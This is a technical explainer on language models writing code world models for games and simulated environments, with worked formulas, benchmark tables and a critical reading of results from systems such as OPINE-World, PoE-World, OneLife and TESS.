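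Exact replay is a harder test than the one in the Gym experiments, where each prediction began from a recorded state. The program is given only the first screen and must carry its own state forward through the whole attempt, so one early mistake can make many later screens wrong. The stricter test is necessary because the screen may not show everything. Lehmann and colleagues point to games with a scrolling view, where two places can look identical even though a step to the right reveals different things in each. A program that started afresh from each screen could not tell the two places apart.

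Exact replay also forces the agent to explain details it might otherwise ignore, such as a counter at the edge of the screen. Some of these details turn out to be clues, but others are decoration, and getting every cell right can take a lot of work. Rodionov's July version lets the agent overwrite parts of the picture it can't explain yet, but each overwrite triggers a warning that a rule may be missing.

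An executor carries out the planner's sequence in the real game and stops at the first wrong prediction. If a wrong rule first causes a wrong prediction at move 4 of a 30-move plan, the agent loses four moves instead of 30 and has an exact counterexample for correcting the rule. The agent did not have to use the executor, though.

The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, reaching an average RHAE of 58.12%, and 8 with GPT-5.4, reaching 41.29%. Rodionov ran both in an environment without general internet access because earlier agents had looked for outside help. Lehmann and colleagues' system has since scored 100% with newer models.

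Each model played each game only once, so the averages are more informative than the individual scores. In the published scores, GPT-5.5 averaged 16.8 points per game more than GPT-5.4, with a standard error of about 8, so it is probably the better model for this system. GPT-5.4 did better on some games. It scored 100% on ft09, where GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%, and completed seven levels of wa30, where GPT-5.5 completed four. One attempt at each game isn't enough to tell whether GPT-5.4 is better at them or was lucky. Technical problems cut short seven of the GPT-5.5 runs, and Rodionov counted the score reached by then, so its true averages may be somewhat higher.

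The runs also can't show how the agent would do on unfamiliar games, because Rodionov developed it mostly on one public game, ls20, and had no access to the private ones. The runs also don't show that the world model was responsible for the scores. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% in the foundation's test, but that test used harder games and gave the model no tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the world model's effect.

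Exact replay doesn't stop the fixation on wrong ideas described earlier, because the agent can patch a wrong program until it reproduces the whole record.

### Choosing the simplest program that fits

One defence against patched programs is to prefer simple ones. The principle of minimum description length makes this precise by choosing the program with the smallest total of

L(program) + L(recordings given the program)

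Both lengths are in bits. The second term is the length of the corrections needed to recover the recordings from the program's predictions. A program that passes exact replay needs no corrections, so among such programs the principle selects the shortest.

Suppose an agent has bumped into walls 40 times. One program lists each of the 40 cases with its result. Another uses a single rule: the agent stays put whenever the target square is a wall. Both reproduce the record, but the first is many times longer and doesn't predict the result of the 41st bump. There are also far fewer short programs than long ones, so a short one is less likely to fit a long record by luck.

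Simplicity can't replace experiments, though. The 85 programs for the bar in tu93 are almost the same length, so length gives little basis for choosing between them. On the door grid, the rule that the door is a wall is shorter than the rule about the key, but it is wrong. An agent that relied only on simplicity would have no reason to touch the door, so it helps to combine simplicity with something like WorldCoder's optimism.

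Rodionov's system applies the principle only loosely. It prompts the agent to simplify its program but doesn't measure the program's length. Besides replacing special cases, the agent has to separate the layout of a level from the rules of the game and drop distinctions that the evidence doesn't require. It may also drop a distinction it needs. In Rodionov's July comparison, these prompts raised the score in three of four settings and lowered it in the fourth, which had the weakest model and the lowest effort.

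The designers of ARC-AGI-3 used a similar idea to keep their games different from one another. They rejected a pair of games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

### Choosing experiments where the model fails

WorldCoder explores only while pursuing a reward it has hypothesized. That doesn't help it find a missing rule about an object that its plans never require it to touch. OPINE-World, Courtis and colleagues' system, also looks for objects whose behaviour its program can't yet explain.

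The system keeps a table of what each action has done to each type of object in each kind of situation. In a game without chance, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. If the effects in one row of the table differ, either the description of the situation is missing something or the row groups together objects that behave differently.

For a row with n observations and m possible effects, the system estimates the probability of effect e from its count C(e), and then computes how mixed the row is:

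q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n) and η = H(q) / log m

H is the entropy, −Σ q log q. The result η is close to 0 when one effect dominates and is 1 when all are equally likely.

If a player has pressed "right" ten times, moving six times and staying put four times, the estimates for the two possible effects are 7/12 and 5/12, and η is 0.98. The language model might suggest that it matters whether a wall is on the right. Splitting the row by that condition gives six cases that all moved (η = 0.54) and four that all stayed put (η = 0.65), for a weighted average of 0.59. The system accepts a new distinction if it lowers η by at least 0.05 and at least one of the new groups has three or more cases, nearly all with the same effect. The program itself must still pass replay.

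The agent can also use the table to choose what to try next. After a split, each group gets an uncertainty of 1 − s/(n + 1), where s is the count of its most common effect. The uncertainty is 0.14 for the open squares and 0.20 for the walls. A situation that the agent has met only once scores 0.50, so it is more promising to test. The language model is given these priorities and decides whether to follow them or pursue a plan for winning. It also keeps notes of guesses that it can't yet turn into code.

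Courtis and colleagues tested the system on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores only 1.5% on them by itself.

| Version | RHAE | Games completed | Levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.4% | 20 of 25 | 160 of 183 |
| Without the table of effects | 58.2% | 12 of 25 | 126 of 183 |

Each version played each game once, but a difference this large and consistent across 25 games is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). Random experiments did not make up for removing the table. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0%, the version without the table scored 53.0%, and a version that replaced the table with approaching random objects a tenth of the time scored 39.5%.

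Judging from the logs, the gain seems to have come from keeping the agent out of repetitive loops. In the game cn04, the agent without the table kept rearranging the same pieces for hundreds of moves, on the assumption that some arrangement would win, and never worked out what a button did. The table steers an agent away from such loops by giving familiar pieces low scores. But it doesn't account for relevance, and in another game the full system used moves on an uncertainty that had nothing to do with the goal.

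The table also improved the programs when every version of the agent had the same evidence. Courtis and colleagues gave each version the same recording of 757 actions from the game g50t, had it write five programs, and tested them on 100,000 new random transitions. The full version's programs predicted 83.9% of these exactly, compared with 71.6% without the table and 66.9% without the written notes. Even the best version mispredicted about one transition in six, so fitting a long recording was not enough to determine the rules.

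Lehmann and colleagues put the cost of running OPINE-World on all 25 games at between $12,400 and $15,200, far more than WorldCoder's $15. A single game could use up to two billion tokens. Most of the tokens go into rereading accumulated evidence.

OPINE-World also depends on the games having no randomness. If a die roll decided whether the player moved, the row for "right" would stay mixed no matter what distinctions the agent added. The system could then keep testing that action after learning all it could about it.

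## Can the program deal with chance and hidden information?

The tests described so far compare a program's prediction with what happened. In backgammon, even a perfect program will usually predict the wrong dice. In poker, the opponent's cards may never appear in the record, so there is nothing to compare a prediction with. Language models have still written working programs for several card games and other uncertain environments. But most tests for these programs check only whether the recorded events are possible in the program, not whether it gets the odds right.

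### Likelihood instead of exact match

Suppose ten rolls of a four-sided die give 3, 1, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 4. Three candidate programs model the die.

| Program | Correct predictions | Recorded rolls it can produce | Likelihood of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 3 | 3 | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Rolls a fair four-sided die | 2.5 on average | 10 of 10 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| Rolls a fair six-sided die | 1.7 on average | 10 of 10 | 1 in 60.5 million |

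Exact match favours the program that always returns 3, which is plainly wrong. The likelihood is the probability that a program would produce exactly this record. For independent rolls o₁, …, oₙ, it is the product of their probabilities:

L = p(o₁) × p(o₂) × … × p(oₙ)

*Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026), a set of slides by a co-author of DeepMind's study of board and card games, compares two programs that model a four-sided die, one correctly and one as a six-sided die. The likelihood of ten observed rolls is (1/4)^10 under the four-sided program and (1/6)^10 under the six-sided one, which puts a third of its probability on fives and sixes that never come up. Each roll multiplies the ratio of the two likelihoods by 1.5, so after ten rolls the correct program's likelihood is 58 times higher.

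Likelihood is harder to compute than exact match. A program that simulates a die returns one roll at a time, not the probability of each roll, so a tester has to run it many times to estimate those probabilities. Likelihood can also be too strict, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded outcomes, and a single outcome with a probability of zero makes the product zero.

### Chance as an extra player

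In the DeepMind study, Lehrach and colleagues kept exact match for most of their tests by taking randomness out of the transition function. They followed OpenSpiel, a library of games that treats chance as an extra player whose moves are dice rolls and card deals. When the program receives a roll of 5 and 2 as chance's move, only one next state is correct, so a script can compare the program's output with the record.

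The language model has to write these main functions for every game:

- `apply_action(state, action)` returns the next state.
- `get_current_player(state)` returns whose turn it is, with −1 for chance and −4 for a finished game.
- `get_legal_actions(state)` lists the allowed moves.
- `get_observations(state)` returns what each player can see.
- `get_rewards(state)` returns each player's reward.

This design tests the consequences of a roll, but not its probability. Lehrach and colleagues describe the probabilities of chance events as part of the program, but the interface printed in their paper has no function for them. Their random-play test picks each possible chance outcome with equal probability. That is right for drawing a card from a shuffled deck, but not for the 21 different rolls in backgammon, where a 5 and a 2 come up twice as often as a double 5.

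### Inference functions

Hidden cards create a problem for the planner as well as for the tests, because a search has to start from some state. Suppose two players each get one card from a deck containing only a jack, a queen and a king, and the higher card wins. A player with the queen knows only that the opponent has the jack or the king.

Lehrach and colleagues use information set Monte Carlo tree search (ISMCTS) for games with hidden information. Each trial draws one possible hidden state, such as the opponent holding the king, and simulates play from there. The planner pools its statistics over all situations that look the same to the player. Without this pooling, it would learn to fold against the king and bet against the jack, which the player can't do without seeing the opponent's card.

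The hidden states come from an inference function, which the language model also writes. It takes one player's observations and actions and returns a possible history of the whole game, including the deals and the opponent's moves. A script checks this history against the player's record by exact replay, with one test for each of the player's turns. The function's inference accuracy is the share of these tests that it passes.

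A history that passes the tests is possible, but it may not be typical. In the three-card game, an inference function that always gives the opponent the jack would pass every test before the cards are shown. The planner would then bet with the queen as if it couldn't lose. Murphy mentions that some inference functions did fail in this way, returning unshuffled cards. Lehrach and colleagues also assume that opponents choose among their legal moves at random, so a raise doesn't count as a sign of a strong hand.

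To filter out bad ones, they generate five programs for each game with hidden information and have the resulting agents play one another. Since the real game isn't available at this stage, one of the two players' programs serves as the game. They drop an agent if its average score is below the best agent's by more than 10% of the observed range of scores.

A tournament also selects the value function, code that estimates how good a position is so that the planner doesn't have to finish the game with random moves. The true value of most positions is unknown, so the only test for this code is the rewards at the end of a game. The language model therefore writes several versions, which compete inside the game program it wrote. Value functions improved play only in Bargaining, a negotiation game, and in generalised tic-tac-toe. Because the tournament runs inside the program, it can't expose a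 value function that relies on one of the program's mistakes.

### Learning without seeing the hidden cards

Lehrach and colleagues trained their programs in two ways. With an *open deck*, the recorded games include all the hidden cards and every player's moves. With a *closed deck*, they include only what one player saw and did. In both cases, the language model can read the rules, and the agent can't see hidden cards when it plays.

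With a closed deck, a script can't check individual transitions because it has no access to the true states. Instead, it tests the inference function and the game program together. The inference function acts as an encoder that turns a player's observations into a full history, and the game program acts as a decoder that must turn this history back into the same observations. Another test plays random moves to check that the game doesn't crash and ends within 1,000 steps.

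These tests have a loophole. A program could let chance choose directly what the player sees next. It would reproduce every record perfectly and be useless for planning. Lehrach and colleagues rely on the written rules and the required functions to prevent this. Likelihood offers a further safeguard. If a hidden history h̃ reproduces the observations o, then

p(o) = Σ p(o | h) p(h) ≥ p(h̃)

where the sum runs over all possible histories h. (The paper prints ≤, but the argument requires ≥.) The probability of one valid history is therefore a lower limit for the likelihood of the observations. In the useless program, chance has a huge number of options at each step, so p(h̃) is tiny. With three hidden rolls of Murphy's die, the limit is 1/64 for the correct program and 1/216 for the six-sided one. Lehrach and colleagues derive this limit but don't use it to select programs.

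### How well the game programs played

The study covers ten games, five of them with hidden information. Lehrach and colleagues describe four of the ten as new: generalised tic-tac-toe, generalised chess, Quadranto and Hand of war. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs from the rules and five recorded games of random play. The agent then played 100 games in each seat against each opponent, with 1,000 search trials per move.

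One opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, with the same rules and recordings as the agent. It had no list of legal moves, and an illegal move lost the game at once. Another opponent used the same planner as the agent, but with the true rules. The table gives wins, losses and draws from the agent's side, or average scores for games with points. For games with hidden information, it gives the open-deck results.

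| Game | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Forfeits by Gemini, of 200 | Against planner with true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Connect four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| Generalised chess | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |
| Quadranto | 166–26–8 | 16 | 17–10–173 |
| Hand of war | 68–118–14 | 16 | 51–133–16 |
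| Bargaining | 8.9 against 4.0 | 1 | 7.8 against 5.4 |
| Leduc poker | +0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Gin rummy | +121.8 | 199 | −115.6 |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their agent beats or matches Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games, with Hand of war as the exception. But in backgammon, generalised chess and gin rummy, the agent won almost entirely because Gemini forfeited by making illegal moves. These results show that a program can keep track of the rules better than a language model can, but they provide little evidence about strategy. The evidence for better play comes from connect four, generalised tic-tac-toe, Quadranto and Bargaining, where forfeits were rare and the agent was clearly ahead.

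The programs for the five games without hidden information passed all their training tests and were almost perfect on new transitions, with 99.93% accuracy in backgammon and 100% in the other four. In backgammon, however, Lehrach and colleagues' agent lost 185 of 200 games to the planner with the true rules. They don't discuss this result, and write that neither player clearly wins any of the five games. The losses could come from wrong odds for the dice, which the printed tests would not detect, or from a rare error in the rules.

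Gin rummy was the clearest failure. After 500 calls to the language model, the programs passed 78% of the training tests and 75% of the new ones according to the results table, though the paper's text gives 84% and 79%. Lehrach and colleagues blame the scoring at the end of a hand. A player "knocks" to end the hand, both players lay out sets and runs, and the opponent may add cards to the knocker's. The program then has to compare the leftover cards and check for a bonus called an undercut. Random play probably rarely produces a hand good enough to knock, so five recordings may include little of this scoring.

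The agent forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against the planner with the true rules. Every average score reported for this game equals 123 points times the difference between the two players' forfeit rates, so forfeits account for the entire score, including the agent's apparent victory over Gemini. The agent lost slightly to random play.

Training with a closed deck was harder. The average number of calls rose from 6 to 99 for Quadranto and from 144 to 338 for Hand of war. In Bargaining, the inference functions passed every training test but only 67% of the new ones. The agent still did better than Gemini in Quadranto, Bargaining and Leduc poker, though its lead in Bargaining shrank to 0.6 points (7.1 against 6.5). In gin rummy, it lost to Gemini by an average of 17 points, although Lehrach and colleagues write that their closed-deck agent continues to beat or match Gemini.

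Surprisingly, the closed-deck agent played better in Hand of war. The open-deck agent lost 119 of 200 games to a random player, while the closed-deck agent won 123. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the language model could invent a simpler representation of the state when it didn't have to match recorded hidden states.

The study came out in October 2025. The abstract of the version that Lehrach and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026 gives the same result of nine out of ten games. A stronger language model might do better at gin rummy. Co-author Carter Wendelken said in a talk, transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), that each step up in model size had produced noticeably better programs and play.

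### Programs that contain the odds

Treating chance as a player works for dice and cards because the outcomes are recorded, but a robot with an unreliable sensor can't tell which of its readings were wrong. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the probabilities into the program. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the Markov decision process from the first section with a probability distribution over starting states and another over observations.

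Their example is a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening gives the correct side with probability 0.85. The agent keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. If it starts at 50–50 and hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" rises to 0.85. After hearing the same thing again, the belief is

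0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97

In larger problems, the agent represents its belief as a collection of guessed states, called particles. After each action, a *particle filter* runs every guess through the program and gives more weight to those that fit the new observation.

Curtis and colleagues' system, POMDP Coder, repairs its programs with Thompson sampling, as WorldCoder does, but scores them by *coverage*:

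coverage = (1/N) Σ 1[ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) > 0 ]

Here xᵢ is a recorded situation and yᵢ is the outcome that followed. The score is the share of recorded outcomes that the program can produce. The system estimates this share by running the program repeatedly and counting an outcome as impossible if it never appears.

Coverage gives the four-sided and six-sided dice the same score. It also gives a perfect score to a tiger program in which listening is right only half the time, and an agent planning with that program would have no reason to listen. Likelihood would reveal the mistake. If 85 of 100 recorded sounds were correct, that record would be more than 500 billion times as likely under a program in which listening is right 85% of the time as under one in which it is right half the time.

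Curtis and colleagues tried measures that compare whole distributions, but found them more prone to overfitting and harder for the language model to interpret than a list of outcomes the program could not produce. They acknowledge that coverage rewards overly broad distributions, which can make an agent search inefficiently.

The system starts with ten human demonstrations and sees the hidden states after each episode. It matched or beat the alternatives in two classic puzzles and five MiniGrid tasks. Learning from its own play also mattered. An agent that had only the demonstrations would walk into lava, because none of them showed that lava was deadly. In another test, a real four-legged robot had to find an apple. The system learned from the demonstrations that the apple was always on one kind of furniture, so the robot searched more efficiently than one that treated every location as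 equally likely.

### Likelihood without hidden states

Often nobody can reveal the hidden states afterwards. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, use likelihood to learn from observations, actions and rewards alone. Their system, Pinductor, moves its particles through the program and compares the observation predicted from each with the real one. To avoid giving near misses a probability of zero, it uses

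p(o | s) ∝ exp( −d(ô, o) / κ )

where ô is the predicted observation, d measures how far it is from the real one, and κ sets how much error the score tolerates. In MiniGrid, if κ is 1 and everything else matches, a particle that gets half of the visible squares right has about an eighth of the weight of a perfect one. A program's score is the average logarithm of these probabilities over the weighted particles, added up over each trajectory.

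The language model then gets the score, the worst mismatches, and situations in which earlier versions of the program disagree about what happens next. A single request to the language model, without this feedback, led to success in 8% of episodes in the lava task, compared with 83% for the full system.

Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder in MiniGrid and on easy Minesweeper boards, although only POMDP Coder had access to the hidden states. It did worse in a block-stacking task, with an average reward of 0.16 against POMDP Coder's 0.35. With the true model in place of the written program, Pinductor's particle filter and planner still reached only 0.26, so the program accounts for only part of the gap. Six and colleagues trace that part to one fact the demonstrations didn't settle: what the gripper does at the end of the row.

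The result also depended on luck. Given the same request for the block-stacking task 50 times, the language model returned an exactly correct program 36% of the time. The method still needs some human knowledge about which mistakes matter, because somebody has to define the distance d for each type of environment.

### Code for the rules and a network for the rest

Some randomness has no simple rule behind it. A café owner can calculate the cost of an order of milk exactly, but not how many customers will come tomorrow. Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *CASSANDRA*, use code only for the quantities that follow fixed rules. For the random ones, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities directly influence which others. With s for the fixed quantities, x for the random ones and a for the action, the prediction splits into two factors:

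p(x′, s′ | s, x, a) = p(s′ | s, x, a) × p(x′ | x, a, s′, s)

The first factor is a program that gives one answer, so a script can test it by checking for an exact match. For the second factor, a language model proposes which quantities influence each other, and a search adjusts these links to fit recorded data. Small neural networks then learn the distributions.

Lymperopoulos and colleagues tested how much the links matter in a simulated coffee shop over 50 days. All four versions used the true simulator for the fixed rules.

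| Links between random quantities | Error in predicted money | Final budget |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and data | 128.8 | 9,951 |
| None | 126.1 | 4,853 |
| Data only, from a random start | 127.3 | 1,670 |
| A chain in random order | 133.2 | 988 |

The errors were nearly the same, but the final budgets differed by a factor of ten. An average error for each quantity doesn't show whether the predicted quantities are consistent with each other. A model without links between quantities can predict a day with many customers and hardly any sales, and a planner may base its decisions on such impossible days. The successful network included a link from customer satisfaction to the number of customers on the same day, although the written description didn't mention this link.

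In a theme park simulator, the full CASSANDRA system avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in about 95% of 36 runs, compared with 29% without links. WALL-E, which has a language model predict each next state, did so in 27%. But WALL-E was so slow that it completed only two rounds of search per decision instead of 90, so the comparison reflects speed as much as accuracy. The planner also had hand-written advice, such as a good ratio of drink shops to food shops. CASSANDRA's main limitation is that somebody has to specify in advance which quantities are random.

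### Predicting the average outcome

A planner that looks only one step ahead may not need a full distribution of outcomes. In *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote programs that predict the average progress of a simple optimiser. At each step, the optimiser flips k randomly chosen bits in a string of 50 and keeps the result unless it is worse. The planner uses the predictions to choose k for each step.

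In LeadingOnes, the score is the number of ones before the first zero. Suppose the string starts with nine ones. To improve, the optimiser must flip the tenth bit and leave the first nine alone. With k = 1, the probability is 1/50, or 2%. With k = 5, it is

C(40, 4) / C(50, 5) = 91,390 / 2,118,760 = 4.3%

because the other four flips must fall among the last 40 bits. Using predictions of this kind, the planner needed 1,045 steps on average, within 6% of the 983 for the best possible policy. The best of the existing rules for adjusting k needed 1,256. In OneMax, which counts all the ones, the planner came within 2% of the best policy, but so did always flipping a single bit.

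The largest difference came in Jump, where the optimiser gets stuck unless it flips exactly the last two zeros at once. The planner succeeded in all 100 runs, while the adaptive rules in the published comparison never did, because they reduce k when progress stops. With a gap of three bits instead of two, the same program succeeded in 78% of runs. With a gap of four it always failed, though even an exact one-step calculation succeeded in only 16% of runs.

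The prompts for these three problems contained the mathematics, so the experiments mainly show that a language model can turn known formulas into useful code. The fourth problem had no such formula, and its program depended on a table of how often each k had led to an improvement in the recorded runs. With this table, the program beat every baseline on all 15 test cases, but with only a verbal description it lost to them.

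Looking further ahead made the results worse. With MCTS, the planner needed 1,273 steps in LeadingOnes, the same as always flipping one bit. Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas argue that the task requires only one step of lookahead. The averages may also be part of the problem. A fair four-sided die averages 2.5 but can't roll 2.5, so a search that continues from the average starts its next step in an impossible state.

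## What happens with physics, images and worlds too large for one program?

Most of the programs described so far model small worlds, whose state comes as named objects or a short list of numbers. Larger worlds bring three further problems. Long programs are hard to repair because correcting one rule can break others that interact with it. The motion of bodies that push and slide against each other depends on shapes, masses and friction, which a written description rarely gives. This is one reason the 2024 programs for MuJoCo robots mostly failed. Camera images must also be converted from pixels into facts that code can use, such as "a door at (2, 1)".

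### Many small programs with weights

The usual solution to the first problem is to split up the program. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write hundreds of short programs for an Atari game, each with a single rule. In Montezuma's Revenge, one program sets the player's horizontal speed to −1 on a conveyor belt when no button is pressed. Another starts a jump when the player presses "fire" on a platform.

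No single rule is right everywhere, so the system turns each program into a probability distribution. If a program sets the speed to −1, that value gets most of the probability and every other speed gets a little. If the program's condition doesn't hold, all speeds are equally likely. The system then multiplies the distributions, which makes the result a "product of experts" (hence PoE):

p(v) = (1/Z) ∏ pᵢ(v)^θᵢ

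Here v is a possible value for one attribute of one object, pᵢ(v) is the probability that program i assigns to v, θᵢ is the program's weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system treats the attributes as independent, so it can do this calculation separately for each.

In an invented example, a player's speed can be −2, 0 or 2. Program A predicts −2 when the player presses "left", and program B predicts 0 when the player touches a wall. Each gives its predicted speed a probability of 0.8 and the other two speeds 0.1 each. Away from walls, B gives every speed a probability of one third, so multiplying A's probabilities by B's and rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves A's prediction unchanged. If the player presses "left" at a wall, both rules apply.

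| Speed | Program A | Program B | Product, weights 1 and 1 | Product, weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With equal weights, the model can't tell whether the player will move. The system fits the weights by maximising the likelihood of the recorded play, or equivalently

Σ log p(recorded value)

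over all attributes and time steps. If the player stayed still in all ten recorded collisions with a wall, the record is about 500 times as likely with weights 1 and 2 as with equal weights, so the fitting raises B's weight. A penalty on large weights stops it from rising forever. A program that is usually wrong ends up with a weight near zero, where it has almost no effect, and the system deletes it if the weight is below 0.01. None of this needs the language model, because a standard numerical optimiser (L-BFGS) can adjust the weights.

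This makes repair much easier. Adding a rule about skulls doesn't require changing the rules about ladders, and a bad rule loses its weight without anyone having to find it in the code. For the same reason, the programs read the game's history instead of sharing hidden variables. With shared variables, a rule that needed a counter for how long the player had been falling would force every other program to handle that counter too.

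### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave their system, PoE-World, a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each game. The Montezuma demonstration never earned a reward. For this game, GPT-4o wrote more than 4,000 lines of code for PoE-World, while WorldCoder's single program had fewer than 100. WorldCoder's program let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. On 1,000 frames of random play, PoE-World predicted 31% of the next observations exactly and WorldCoder 10%.

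Both systems used the same planner, which first works out which objects the player can reach from which others and then searches for the individual moves. A Pong score is the point difference in a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player got the first key. The alternative versions rearrange familiar objects, and neither system had a demonstration for them. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier.

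| Agent | Pong | Pong with three balls | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still lost clearly at Pong. The Montezuma result is more impressive, because the player needs at least 100 actions to reach the first reward, and PPO never found it. But the scores of 100 don't reflect how often PoE-World failed. Because the planner is partly random, Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran it nine times on each version, and it got the key only five times in the original game and four times in the new layout.

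The product can also predict impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are inside the floor. The language model therefore also writes constraints, for example that the player's feet must line up with the top of a conveyor belt. Without the constraints, the planner succeeded in two of nine tries in each version, although the share of exactly predicted observations hardly changed (30% against 31% in the original game). Nine tries are too few to measure the effect well, but slightly wrong positions could plausibly ruin a long plan.

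### Rules with preconditions

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a more complicated world, with less help. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single run in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. Zombies chase the player, and much depends on chance. A language model explores the game. It has general knowledge that such games have enemies, resources and tools, but it gets no specific rules, goals or rewards.

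Each rule, or "law", in OneLife has a precondition, which tests whether the law applies to the current state and action, and an effect, which gives probabilities for only the attributes that the law changes. After the run, a script lists everything that changed at each step, and the language model writes a law for each change. A fight with a zombie, for example, produces one law for the player's lost health and another for the zombie's movement. OneLife combines the laws in a weighted product like PoE-World's, but it includes only laws whose preconditions hold and that concern the attribute being predicted. The fitting also adjusts only the weights of laws that applied.

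To test the result, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with 6 to 10 altered ones, such as a state in which the player has made a pickaxe without the materials. A good model should give the true state the highest probability. The mean reciprocal rank is the average score over these tests, where the true state scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The last column gives the number of edits needed to turn a predicted state into the true one.

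| Method | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's fitting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife beat the version with PoE-World's fitting in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it still ranked the true state first less than a fifth of the time. Khan and colleagues think PoE-World's approach does worse because irrelevant programs add uniform predictions, which make the result noisy. But a uniform prediction cancels out of the product, as the wall example shows, so some other difference between the two versions probably matters more.

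The OneLife paper also tested whether OneLife could choose the better of two hand-written plans in each of three scenarios. In one, a weakened player either fights two zombies at once or first gathers wood and makes a sword. OneLife preferred the better plan in all three. This is encouraging for plans that average 18 steps, but random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

Household tasks involve many objects but few kinds of action, so a world model for them can be divided more simply, by type of action. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents a home as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. For each type of action, a GPT-4.1 model writes one function that checks whether the action is possible and another that updates the graph. The same `open` function works for a fridge and a cabinet. Writing all the functions for the entire experiment took only about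 2,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens.

The planner uses A* search, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest value of

number of steps so far + 3 × number of goal conditions not yet met

Three is a rough guess at the number of steps needed for each condition. The language model also removes pointless actions during the search, such as closing a cupboard the agent has just opened. This halved the number of search steps but requires about 50 calls to the language model per task, so the compute needed for planning is no longer negligible.

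In VirtualHome, a household simulator, TESS completed 85.1% of tasks with familiar kinds of objects and 71.4% of harder tasks with new ones. ReAct, which uses no world model, completed 55.2% and 21.7%. In unfamiliar rooms in ALFWorld, TESS reached 98.5%, compared with 91.8% for the best alternative. These figures cover the whole agent, including its exploration and its translation of instructions into goals, so they don't measure how accurate the functions are.

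Writing one function per action makes a model easy to write and check, but the model can't represent events that happen without an action. TESS can't model a changing environment or actions with uncertain results, so it couldn't model Crafter's zombies. The weighted product can include such events, but it needs a much larger collection of rules.

### One program from well-chosen examples

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes back to a single program. When a player touches a ladder and a platform at the same time, several rules may apply, and ordinary code can state which rule takes priority. *Mind-Studio* improves the examples that the language model sees before it writes the program.

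Most recorded frames show only ordinary movement. Mind-Studio therefore scores each transition by how much it might reveal, adding points for objects that change, contacts that begin or end, and events such as a lost life. Dong and colleagues call this an entropy score, but it is a weighted count. Mind-Studio then keeps mainly the highest-scoring transitions and describes only what changed in each, so 279 transitions fit into a prompt that would otherwise hold 17. The prompt also includes a "skill file" with the game's layout, objects and actions. The language model writes the program in a single pass because further rounds of repair didn't help consistently.

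The program Qwen3-Coder wrote for Montezuma's Revenge predicted the player's exact next position in 46% of new transitions. Accuracy fell to 24% without the skill file, and to 8% with 17 complete, consecutive transitions instead of the 279 selected ones. The last comparison removes both the selection and the compression, so it can't show which of them helped.

Dong and colleagues also compared Mind-Studio with PoE-World by holding down a button for eight frames and checking whether each had predicted exactly where the player ended up. For the actions that a Qwen3-Coder planner chose in Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio was right 48.7% of the time and PoE-World 0.3%. The difference was smaller over all the actions the planner considered (25% against 12%) and on states from random play (12% against 3%). Averaged over five planners, Mind-Studio was far ahead in the shooting game Assault (91%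 against 36%) and slightly ahead in Alien and Skiing.

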